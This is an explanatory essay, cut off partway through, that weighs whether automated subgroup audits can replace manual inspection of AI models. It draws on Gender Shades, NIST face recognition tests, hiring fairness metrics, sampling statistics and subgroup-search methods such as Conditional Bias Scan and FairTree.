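# Can Automated Subgroup Audits of AI Models Replace Manual Inspection?

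## What subgroup audits and manual inspection are

A subgroup audit computes an AI model's results separately for each of many groups and compares them. The groups can be people, such as women over 60, or kinds of input, such as photographs taken in snow. In manual inspection, people read or view individual inputs and outputs and judge them. Both methods are used to find where a model works badly. A widely used model produces far more output than any staff could read, which makes the idea of replacing manual inspection with automated audits appealing. Whether audits can replace it depends on the information each method uses and produces.

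An audit uses a set of test cases, the model's output on each, a label that assigns each case to a group, and a measure such as the error rate. Most measures also need ground truth, the answers that count as correct. The audit produces a table with one row per group. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) describes the standard procedure as splitting the test data by group and computing the measure separately for each, along with statistics such as a confidence interval, a range that indicates how uncertain the figure is.

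Splitting results by subgroup can reveal failures that an average hides. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) describe a system tested on 90 cases from group A and 10 from group B that gets every A case right and every B case wrong. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but it is useless to group B. They call the practice "disaggregated evaluation" and avoid the word "audit" because in other industries an audit is an official examination with agreed parties and responsibilities, and it covers procedures and documents as well as outputs. Others use the word more freely. In Scheffler's *Opening AI's black box* (2026), Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, describes an AI audit as systematically probing a system from outside by measuring its outputs. A subgroup audit is narrower still, consisting of measuring a system's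 performance on each subgroup and comparing the results, whoever does it.

In manual inspection, a person judges individual cases against some standard of what a good output looks like, written down or not. The person gives a verdict on each case and, if they notice a pattern, states a hypothesis about it. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) used a simple version as a baseline for judging automated tools in an experiment with 15 participants. They showed participants a random, unsorted sample of images that an object detector had got wrong and asked them to describe a group on which the detector does badly. A typical hypothesis would be that the model misses stop signs in snow.

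Sentences like that are what inspection is good for. The reader needs no group labels and may notice something that nobody had thought to measure. The sentence may also be false: a few snowy stop signs among the errors prove little until someone counts the snowy stop signs that the detector got right. Johnson and colleagues therefore checked each hypothesis by calculation. If *D* is the full set of cases, Φ the group within it and *f* the model, then

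Gap(*f*, Φ) = accuracy of *f* on *D* − accuracy of *f* on Φ

and the hypothesis counts as correct if the gap exceeds a chosen threshold τ. This is a subgroup audit of a single group. The laborious part was finding Φ. Going through every photograph to mark the matching ones would have taken too long, so they had software rank the images by similarity to the description and then labelled by hand up to 40 that really matched.

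### Gender Shades

The best-known subgroup audit, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classified photographed faces as male or female. Existing test sets were poorly suited to this audit. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark of 500 people, 79.6% had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. So Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden.

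Three annotators, including the two researchers, labelled each face for gender and for skin type on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale used in dermatology. A dermatologist supplied the definitive skin labels. The gender labels were based on names, titles and the appearance of the photograph. The researchers then grouped types I to III as "lighter" and types IV to VI as "darker", so a one-step labelling error changes a face's group only if it confuses types III and IV. They tested the versions of the programs on sale in April and May 2017. The table shows the percentage of faces in each group that each program misclassified.

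| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Darker skin | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter skin | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

A vendor looking only at the top row could have called any of these products ready for market. The rows for women and for darker skin show higher error rates, but neither shows how high the rates were for darker-skinned women, who made up 21.3% of the faces and between 61.0% and 72.4% of the errors. The overall error rate also depends heavily on who is in the test set. With the same group error rates on IJB-A's mix of people, Microsoft's program would have had an overall error rate of about 2.2% instead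 of 6.3%.

An audit's result also depends on the threshold for flagging a gap. The error rate for darker-skinned women exceeded the rate for all faces by 14.5 percentage points for Microsoft, 24.5 for Face++ and 22.6 for IBM. With the 20-point threshold that Johnson and colleagues use as an illustration, an auditor would flag Face++ and IBM but pass Microsoft, even though darker-skinned women accounted for about seven in ten of the Microsoft program's errors.

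The European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform in pose than the African ones, which could also have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the South African parliament alone, using 437 people with comparable photographs and a wide range of skin types. The pattern held, and all of Microsoft's errors in this group were on darker-skinned women. They concluded that image quality could not fully account for the gap. They left the cause open, adding that skin colour itself might not fully explain the gap either, since it may go together with facial geometry or styles of gender presentation that were rare in the training data.

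Barocas and colleagues recount that follow-up work found the three companies had acted on the disparities the audit found. One later announced that it would stop developing face-based AI, and another said it would not sell face recognition to US police departments.

### The quantities an audit computes

Error rate is only one measure, and auditing a tool that makes decisions about people requires several. Suppose a hiring tool gives every applicant a score of 0.8 or 0.2, meant as the probability that the person would do the job well, and sends everyone with 0.8 to interview. A hundred people apply from each of two groups. Suppose also that someone knows which applicants are suitable, although no real employer knows this about the people it rejected.

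| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable, selected (score 0.8) | 40 | 20 |
| Unsuitable, selected (score 0.8) | 10 | 5 |
| Suitable, rejected (score 0.2) | 10 | 15 |
| Unsuitable, rejected (score 0.2) | 40 | 60 |
| Selection rate | 50/100 = 50% | 25/100 = 25% |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 5/65 = 8% |
| False negative rate | 10/50 = 20% | 15/35 = 43% |
| Suitable among those scoring 0.8 | 40/50 = 80% | 20/25 = 80% |
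| Suitable among those scoring 0.2 | 10/50 = 20% | 15/75 = 20% |
| Impact ratio | 1.0 | 25%/50% = 0.5 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that the tool selects, and the impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. The false positive rate is the share of a group's unsuitable applicants whom the tool selects, and the false negative rate is the share of its suitable applicants whom the tool rejects. A tool is calibrated for a group if, among members with a given score, the share who turn out to be suitable equals that score.

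These measures give conflicting results for the same 200 people. The tool is perfectly calibrated, since 80% of applicants who score 0.8 are suitable in both groups, but it rejects 43% of group B's suitable applicants and only 20% of group A's. Group B has fewer suitable people (35 against 50), and when groups differ in this way, a tool with imperfect scores cannot equalise calibration and both error rates at once, so someone has to decide which measure counts.

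The impact ratio can also be misleading on its own. Suppose the employer picks 25 more people at random from group B's rejects. Group B's selection rate rises to 50% and the impact ratio to a perfect 1.0, but on average only five of the 25 will be suitable. The false negative rate falls to 29%, still worse than group A's, and the false positive rate rises from 8% to 38%.

The ratio needs no ground truth, so an employer can compute it from records of who applied and who got through. New York City law requires it. Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool that hasn't had a bias audit in the past year. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), requires that audit to calculate selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. According to a summary in the National Law Review, auditors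 must also compute impact ratios, including for combinations of sex with race or ethnicity, but may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

The usual benchmark for the ratio is the four-fifths rule, from federal guidelines of 1978. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) generally regards a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, so group B's 0.5 would count. Smaller differences can still count if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not if they are based on small numbers. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines and projected final action for November 2026. The federal personnel office, OPM, has removed references to them from its own regulations, citing a Justice Department opinion of June 9, 2026 that they are unlawful. Even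 if the guidelines are rescinded, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, under which applicants can sue over selection procedures with unequal effects, would remain in force.

### The claim as an argument

The case for letting audits take over can be set out in five premises.

1. People cannot inspect enough of a model's cases to find its failures.
2. The failures that matter fall on groups that the audit can specify beforehand or find by search.
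3. The data can settle whether each of those groups fares worse.
4. The scoring is right: the measure and the ground truth capture what people care about.
5. The system under test is the system in use.

Therefore, subgroup audits can do the job of manual inspection.

Premise 1 gives a reason to look for a substitute for manual inspection, but it doesn't support any particular substitute, because inspection and audits could both be inadequate. The case that audits are good enough depends on all of premises 2 to 5.

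Gender Shades shows how demanding each premise is. It found the failure on darker-skinned women because its designers chose to examine skin type and gender together; it would have missed a failure on people with glasses (premise 2). It could measure that failure because the new collection held about 270 darker-skinned women. IJB-A had 22, so a single extra error would have moved the rate by four and a half points (premise 3). The audit's ground truth was a binary label for perceived gender, which Buolamwini and Gebru call reductionist (premise 4). The two researchers also expected higher error rates on everyday photographs, because the audit's portraits had steady light and a fixed pose (premise 5). None of this undermines what the audit found, but it would have limited what a clean result from the same design could show.

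The conclusion is also ambiguous, because "replace" can mean three different arrangements. In the most radical, nobody reads cases, and someone decides based only on the audit's table of results. Premises 2 to 5 must then hold without help from manual inspection, because nobody could notice that the labels are wrong or that the measure fails to capture what matters.

Under a more cautious arrangement, people read only what the audit flags. In the hiring example, an impact ratio of 0.5 would lead a reviewer to read the files of group B's rejected applicants, which include the 15 suitable ones. An audit that tested only calibration would flag nothing, so no one would read those files. Reading flagged cases weeds out false alarms and may explain real ones, but it cannot help with failures the audit doesn't flag.

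Or people may design and check the audit and give up only the survey of outputs. They choose the groups, verify the labels and the scoring, and make sure the version under test is the one in service. Gender Shades came close to this. Human annotators looked at all 1,270 faces to label them, but nobody had to read through the programs' answers to find a pattern. The claim is easiest to defend in this form, but this form also saves the least labour. Careful designers can catch bad labels or an outdated version, but all three arrangements will miss a failure on a group that nobody thought of and no search turned up, because nobody reads the cases where it would show.

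## How much human reviewers can cover

The argument's first premise is that people cannot inspect enough of a model's cases to find its failures. A short calculation supports this for failures on small groups. Suppose a group makes up 1% of a model's traffic, and the model errs on 10% of that group's cases and 2% of everyone else's. If a reviewer reads 1,000 outputs picked at random, on average ten will come from the group and one of those will be wrong, compared with about 20 errors among the other 990.

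The reviewer may not see that one error. Each output has a 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001 chance of being an error on a member of the group, so the chance of seeing none in 1,000 outputs is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If one does appear, nothing distinguishes it from the 20 others. A reviewer would probably need to see two or three before suspecting a pattern. The chance of seeing at least two is 26%, and the chance of seeing at least three is 8%.

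A program can work on the same problem by counting errors if it has a group label and a correct answer for every case. Of a million outputs, 10,000 belong to the group, and the program finds about 1,000 errors among them, an error rate five times that of the other outputs. A reviewer sampling at random would have to go through about 100,000 outputs to read just 1,000 of the group's cases. At a minute each, that would take 42 forty-hour weeks. Volumes are high even in hiring, where one vendor had 2,404 applications per position. The developer can rerun the program after each model update, but a reviewer would have to repeat the reading.

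Part of this advantage comes from the group label, not from automation. A reviewer who uses the label to pull 50 of the group's outputs can expect five errors and has a 0.5% chance of seeing none. Fifty outputs from elsewhere would contain about one error. A person can therefore check a suspicion about one group in an hour or two. To check 200 groups this way, someone would still have to choose the groups, and reviewers would have to read 10,000 outputs.

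### What a clean review proves

A reviewer who finds no failures has learned something, and a formula from medical statistics says how much. If the true failure rate is *p* and the reviewer reads *n* independent cases, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives this bound for small trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large *n* the bound is close to 3/*n*. This approximation is the "rule of three", which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for samples of more than 30.

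| Cases read without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Random outputs needed to get that many cases from a 1% group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 3,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 10,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 100,000 |

The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for age and sex groups in drug trials. The reviewer in the example checks only ten outputs from the small group, which matches the table's top row. Even if all ten are correct, the group's error rate could be as high as 26%.

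Organisations often describe their checks by the share of outputs that people read, but the failure rate that a review can rule out depends on the number read. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, an opinion column, imagines an insurer whose AI goes from 1,000 to 5,000 decisions a week while the reviewed share drops from 10% to 5%. The column treats this as weaker oversight, though it is better in one respect. Reviewers now read 250 decisions instead of 100, so by the rule of three, a week in which they find no failures bounds the failure rate at 1.2% instead of 3%. But because the AI makes more decisions, that lower rate still allows 60 bad decisions a week to go unnoticed, up from 30.

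### Face recognition at a scale nobody could read

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has shown how large automated audits can be with enough data. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US mugshots, visa applications, applications for immigration benefits and border crossings. Unlike the programs tested in Gender Shades, which guess a person's gender, these algorithms decide whether two photographs show the same person. They can wrongly match two different people (a false positive) or fail to match two photographs of one person (a false negative).

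False positive rates varied far more between groups than false negative rates, often by a factor of 10 and sometimes by more than 100. False negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. In the immigration application photographs, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common among Eastern Europeans, although several algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces. In the US mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates. Women had more false positives than men, and children and the elderly had more than middle-aged adults. Some highly accurate algorithms for searching a database showed no detectable difference in false positives between groups.

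These results describe the algorithms of 2019. NIST still runs the tests, and its *FRTE Demographics* compares one-to-one matching algorithms across 50 groups, formed from five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (updated December 2025) describes the leading algorithms as very accurate but finds that most still distribute their errors unevenly. Some developers, including the German vendor Cognitec, have reduced the differences since 2019. Cognitec's worst results were for West African women aged 65 and over, and its false match rate for them fell from 1.9% to 0.5% between 2018 and 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. In the June 2026 talk *Face Recognition*, Grother reported broad gains in accuracy but still listed demographics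 among the caveats.

The algorithms now differ widely. In NIST's current test of database searches, one algorithm produces about 200 times as many false positives for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. For another, no group's rate is more than three times that of Eastern European women. Part of the first gap arises because the database holds 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, which gives the algorithm more than three times as many chances to make a false match. Adjusting for this with NIST's approximation reduces the factor to about 60.

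Nobody could have found most of this by manual inspection. NIST gives the false match rates of one algorithm at a setting meant to produce 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons. For Polish men aged 20 to 35, the rate is about 1 in 16,000. By the rule of three, a reviewer would need to compare about 48,000 pairs of photographs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one false match. For Nigerian women over 65, the rate is about 1 in 72, so 215 pairs would be enough, and a reviewer with a reason to check that group could have found the failure in a day.

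Face recognition, though, is unusually easy to audit automatically. The government's records already identify the person in each photograph, so a program can score millions of comparisons without anyone judging them. The records also give each person's sex, age and either race or country of birth. A chatbot's answers come with no answer key or description of the user. Even for face recognition, someone still has to read the results, which in the 2019 study included more than 1,200 pages of charts.

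### NIST on monitoring systems in use

NIST's evidence on AI systems already in service is mostly testimony. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops with outside experts and federal agencies in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) list "scaling human-driven monitoring alongside rapid rollouts" among the barriers. They cite the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who warns that people may not keep up with the speed and complexity of live monitoring. Workshop participants added that requiring a human reviewer raises costs and that qualified staff are hard to hire.

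This supports premise 1, but only as the opinion of people who do the work, because Rao and colleagues did not measure how much reviewers cover or how many failures they miss. They also report that automated checks are hampered because the correct answers for a deployed system's outputs often arrive late, cost a lot or do not exist. Without those answers, a program cannot score the outputs unless a language model does the grading, which is cheaper than paying people but introduces errors of its own. They list how to balance automated monitoring with human checks as an open question.

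### How reliable reviewers are

The arithmetic so far assumes that a reviewer recognises every failure in the cases they read. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against this assumption in medicine, where people should ask how thorough the search was before drawing strong conclusions from a count of zero. If a reviewer notices only a fraction *s* of the failures, the rule of three becomes 3/(*sn*), so a reviewer who catches half of them has to read twice as many cases to support the same claim.

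People are more likely to miss things that are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reading text is a different task, but if the first reviewer missed 30% of the errors they read, their chance of noticing none from the small group would rise from 37% to 50%.

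Fatigue seems to matter less, at least over a single day. In *Long Radiology Workdays Reduce Detection and Accommodation Accuracy*, Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2010) had 40 radiologists and trainees look for fractures in X-rays before and after a day's work. Their average accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.852, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Reviewers also disagree about what counts as a failure. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, hired people to rank the outputs of OpenAI's models. These raters had passed a screening test and received written instructions, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Some of that disagreement reflects differences of taste, but when failures are rare, reviewers' mistakes can outnumber them. In the example of 1,000 outputs, a reviewer who wrongly marks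 5% of the good ones as errors adds about 49 false errors to the 21 real ones.

Human judgment can introduce group differences too. Police sometimes set a face recognition system to return a fixed number of candidates, say 50, for every search, and a person then decides whether any of them match. Grother and colleagues point out that the outcome depends on the reviewer. They cite evidence that people are often poor at this task and vary widely in ability, even without time pressure, and that their accuracy depends partly on how their own sex and race relate to those of the faces. A reviewer who sees the system's verdict first may also defer to it.

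All this weakens the case for manual inspection, but automated audits usually depend on human judgment too. Unless the correct answer is already on file, as it is for a passport photograph, their ground truth usually comes from human raters, whose mistakes carry into the audit. But an audit can reuse the same labelled cases many times, which makes it practical to have several people label each one and to settle disagreements. Gender Shades did something like this with three annotators and a dermatologist.

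### What close reading can find

Defenders of manual inspection can accept these numbers and still argue that estimating error rates was never its main purpose. Reading a few cases closely can reveal a kind of failure that nobody had thought to count. Suppose a hiring tool writes a short summary of each CV, and its owner audits selection rates by sex and race. Someone reading the summaries notices that one describes an applicant as having been dismissed, when the CV shows only a two-year gap between jobs. The selection rates would not have revealed this. One example shows that the tool can invent a dismissal, and once someone has described the problem, software can pull every CV with a gap so that people can check how often it happens.

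By the rule of three, someone who reads 300 random outputs has a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of any given failure that affects 1% of them. An audit that measures the wrong thing can't find that failure, however many cases it covers. Rao and colleagues report that participants in the NIST workshops named a related problem, the "streetlight effect", as a major challenge in monitoring. This is the habit of searching where data are easiest to get. An employer can easily compute selection rates from records it already keeps, but can't easily count false statements in summaries that way.

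The reply is strongest for failures that are fairly common and easy to recognise. If a failure affects one output in 10,000, a person reading 300 outputs has only about a 3% chance of seeing it. Readers can also overlook something strange while searching for something else. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in lung scans and inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty did not report seeing it. Reviewers working through a checklist may miss unexpected failures in much the same way, so anyone looking for such failures should have at least some of the outputs read without a checklist.

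Close reading also struggles to detect failures that no single case can show. In the earlier hiring example, a reader could go through the files of all 25 suitable applicants the tool rejected and rightly conclude that each deserved an interview. But those files wouldn't show that the tool had rejected a much larger share of group B's suitable applicants than of group A's, because those shares also depend on how many suitable applicants from each group the tool accepted.

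## Which groups to compare

An audit that compares men with women, and Black people with white people, can pass a tool that accepts everyone in some combinations of race and sex and no one in others. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the population is half Black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women in each half. The tool accepts every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else, so it accepts half of each group the audit compares.

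| Share accepted | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who checks race and sex separately sees only rates of 50% and impact ratios of 1.0, even though the ratio for Black women is 0. Kearns and colleagues call this "fairness gerrymandering" and note that it can happen by accident or on purpose.

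The example bears on the second premise of the argument for replacing manual inspection, that the failures that matter fall on groups the audit can specify beforehand or find by search. An auditor could check combinations of attributes too, but their number grows fast as attributes are added. Suppose an employer records ten attributes with four possible values each. The auditor defines a group by fixing each attribute at one of its four values or leaving it open, which gives 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. A computer can check all of those, but 30 such attributes would give about 10²¹, far too many to check one by one.

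An auditor who combines at most two of the ten attributes has only 760 groups to check. That is enough to catch the failure in the example, but a failure confined to Black women over 60 would be diluted by the results of younger Black women or of older people of other races.

### Fairness across a class of groups

Checking every conceivable set of people would not work either. As Kearns and colleagues point out, any imperfect model is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong, and an auditor could always draw up that set afterwards. They therefore fix a class of groups *G* in advance, such as all combinations of the recorded attributes. For each group *g* in the class, let

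α(*g*) = the share of the population that belongs to *g*

β(*g*) = the difference between the selection rate in *g* and the overall selection rate, ignoring its sign

The tool satisfies statistical parity over *G*, with tolerance γ, if α(*g*) × β(*g*) ≤ γ for every group *g* in *G*. In the example, Black women make up 25% of the population and their selection rate is 50 percentage points below the overall rate, so α(*g*) × β(*g*) = 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

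Multiplying the gap by the group's size keeps tiny groups from dominating the result by chance, but it can also let severe harm to a small group go undetected. If a tool accepts half of all applicants but nobody from a group that makes up 1% of them, the product is 0.005. A one-percentage-point gap for half the population gives the same figure. An auditor who cares about small groups would have to set a very low tolerance or report β separately.

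Finding the unfairly treated group with the largest product of share and gap amounts to learning to predict the tool's decisions from people's recorded attributes, a familiar problem in machine learning. Suppose the tool accepts half of all applicants. In the example, guessing "rejected" for Black women and "accepted" for everyone else is right 75% of the time. In general, a group with share α and gap β yields a guessing rule that is right with probability 1/2 + 2αβ. The reverse also holds, because any rule that beats 50% picks out a group whose selection rate differs from the average.

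Kearns and colleagues prove a formal version of this for selection rates and false positive rates. They show that auditing is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, in which an algorithm must find a rule in a given class that beats guessing by at least a small margin whenever some rule in the class beats it by a certain larger margin. "Agnostic" means that no rule in the class has to be perfect. Computer scientists had already shown, under standard assumptions, that no algorithm can do this efficiently on all possible data, even when the rules are simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes. Because the two tasks are equivalent, the same limit applies to auditing.

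This result describes the worst case, and real data are usually easier. Logistic regression and boosting, for example, routinely learn useful rules in classes that are hard in theory. Because the equivalence holds for each data set separately, a method that can predict the tool's decisions on particular data can also find the unfairly treated group there. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression in this way to audit a model that predicted which of 1,994 US communities had high rates of violent crime. They searched groups defined by weighted sums of 18 attributes, most of them related to race. They found that standard training methods produced the same kind of subgroup violation as in their example. Retraining removed the violation but raised the error rate from about 12% for the most accurate model to 21% for one with no measurable unfairness.

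When a search finds a group, anyone can confirm the gap by counting. But because of the theorem, finding nothing doesn't prove that no such group exists, since the search may have failed. Linear regression, for instance, would miss the group in the opening example. Neither race nor sex alone is related to acceptance in that population, so a regression on the two attributes gives both a weight of zero. A program that lists every combination of race and sex would find the problem immediately.

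The same idea extends to scores. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed at about the same time, requires a tool to be calibrated within every group in a large class, so that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance in each group. In the earlier hiring example, 40 of the 50 group A applicants who scored 0.8 were suitable. Suppose ten of the 50 are over 60, and only four of those ten are suitable, compared with 36 of the other 40. The tool is calibrated for group A as a whole, but group A applicants over 60 who score 0.8 have only a 40% chance of being suitable.

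### A search step by step

Programs that search tables of recorded attributes for groups a model serves badly are often called slice finders. *SliceLine* (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) describes the aim as finding the few slices, such as women with PhDs, on which a model does much worse than on the data as a whole. Because slices may overlap, the number of candidates is huge.

In *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023) present Conditional Bias Scan, a method for searching subgroups without testing every one. They applied it to COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. One of their searches looked for false positives among Black defendants.

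1. The auditor chooses the failure to look for. Here that means keeping only the defendants who did not reoffend and recording which of them COMPAS had marked as high risk.
2. The program estimates how likely each Black defendant would have been to get that mark if COMPAS had treated them like comparable defendants of other races. It learns this from the other defendants, giving more weight to those whose age, sex, charges and record resemble those of the Black defendants.
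3. The program starts with a random group and improves its definition one attribute at a time, choosing the set of values that gives the highest score while the other attributes stay fixed. An attribute with ten values has 1,023 possible sets, but the scoring formula guarantees that checking ten of them is enough. When no change helps, the program starts again from another random group. Boxer and colleagues ran 500 rounds.
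4. The program compares the winning score with the best scores the search would produce if there were no bias, which allows for the number of groups it has tried.

The score measures how much better the data fit if we assume the group's odds of being marked high risk are *q* times the expected odds, rather than equal to them. It rises with both the size of the group and the gap between its expected and actual rates. If 100 people each had an expected chance of 20% and 44 were marked, the best-fitting *q* is about 3.1 and the score is 14.7. If 11 out of 25 were marked, the rates are the same but the score is only 3.7.

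In the COMPAS data, the search selected Black men. Among men who did not reoffend, COMPAS had marked 44% of Black men and 19% of men of other races as high risk. With women included, the figures were 42% for Black defendants and 20% for defendants of other races, so restricting the comparison to men widened the racial gap by only three points.

COMPAS scores were about equally well calibrated for defendants under 25 and for older ones. An audit by age alone would therefore have missed that, among men with at most five prior offences, those aged 25 or over reoffended less often than younger men with the same number of priors and similar scores.

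Boxer and colleagues also planted biases in 100 partly artificial data sets and measured how much the group each method found overlapped with the group actually affected. Their method did better than Kearns and colleagues' search, except that the two were similar for one type of bias when it covered the whole protected class. It also describes groups in words a reviewer can use, whereas a weighted sum of 18 attributes is hard to interpret. However, someone has to choose the protected class, cut continuous attributes such as age into bands and check that the estimates in step 2 are sound. The search can also stop at a group that is the best among similar groups but not the best overall.

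### Age bands, speed and long lists

Cutting age into bands can hide a failure. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) avoids this problem with a method from educational testing. Suppose a model grades students' essays. The program sorts the students by age and keeps a running total of the model's errors, each measured against the average error. If age makes no difference, the total stays near zero. If the model marks younger students too low, the total moves steadily away from zero until the age where the problem stops, then turns back. If the total gets too far from zero to be explained by chance, the program splits the students at the age where it was furthest and repeats the test in each group with all the attributes.

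Debelak, who designed FairTree, compared it with SliceLine by simulating 600 students aged 13 to 18 and a bias that affected only those under 15. FairTree detected the bias in every simulated data set. SliceLine needs ages grouped into bands, so Debelak divided them into quarters. The second quarter ran from about 14¼ to 15½, which mixed affected and unaffected students, and SliceLine flagged something in 7% of the data sets. SliceLine's results also depended heavily on one setting. It found nothing at the default setting. At the more sensitive setting, when there was no real difference to find, it raised a false alarm in 94% of data sets with 100 cases but only 3% of those with 1,000.

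FairTree also separates two kinds of failure. A model may consistently mark non-native speakers too low, which Debelak calls bias, or it may mark some correctly and others almost at random, which is a difference in variance. An average error near zero could hide the second kind.

FairTree can still identify the wrong attribute. In one simulation, the model penalised one essay topic, and boys and girls tended to choose different topics. FairTree always detected a problem but identified the right cause only 66% of the time. It also makes its first split only if some single attribute shows a difference. If a model's errors followed the pattern in the opening example, with the gaps cancelling out by race and by sex, FairTree would therefore stop before checking any combination.

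An exhaustive search avoids that, and *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) makes it faster. The program measures performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Before examining the subgroups of, say, married women, it calculates the worst AUC that any of them could have. If that AUC is not low enough to make the list of worst groups, the program skips them all. This cut the search from about 20 hours to 12 minutes on one large census data set, but in other settings it saved no time or slowed the search down.

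The program searches one part of the data and tests what it finds on another. This matters because the worst groups in a large search often look bad only by chance. In the census data, the five groups with the lowest AUC averaged 25 members, and only one passed the test on fresh data. When Siegl and colleagues made the score favour larger and more balanced groups, 99 of the top 100 passed. The five worst now averaged 6,753 members, but their AUC was only about 0.05 below that of the whole data set.

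The choice of measure also affects which groups the search finds. Siegl and colleagues planted a failure by reversing a model's scores for 54 people. Their full method ranked that group first when it used AUC. With two other common measures, none of the top ten groups matched more than a tenth of the planted one.

A thorough search can leave people with a long list to read. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) used 60,998 hospital stays and 91 features, most of them illnesses, to test a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate. An exhaustive search of all single features and pairs examined 34,716 groups and flagged 748, many of which contained nearly the same patients under different descriptions. The paper's method, AFISP, flagged 13 groups, all among the 748.

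AFISP gets a shorter list by working in the opposite order. It first finds the part of the data, a tenth in this case, on which the model is expected to do worst, and then learns short rules that describe who is in it. The model's AUC was 0.986 overall, but 0.91 for patients with sepsis and 0.83 for those who also had acute respiratory failure. The lowest figure, 0.81, was for 562 patients with anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease. In 50 trials with a planted failure, however, AFISP found it 83% of the time, compared with 95% for the exhaustive search, though with so few trials the difference could be chance.

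People chose the 91 features but took no other part in producing the 13 groups, which is good evidence for premise 2. But Subbaswamy and colleagues present AFISP as an aid to human experts, and they warn that it cannot find a failure on patients with HIV if the data include few or no such patients. None of these programs can identify a group unless a recorded attribute describes it.

### The pymetrics study

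An audit can't compare groups by an attribute the auditor leaves out, even if everyone has that attribute on file. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied pymetrics, a company whose software screens job applicants by how they play online games. The games measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database. The model then either recommended each applicant or did not, and employers usually rejected those it did not recommend.

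The data cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The company says it tries to remove bias from every model. Its researchers had earlier compared selection rates across all applications and found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines.

When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all their data, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But the guidelines apply to each job separately, so they repeated the test for each position. They counted adverse impact where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

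| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled selection rate (white: 58.3%) | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
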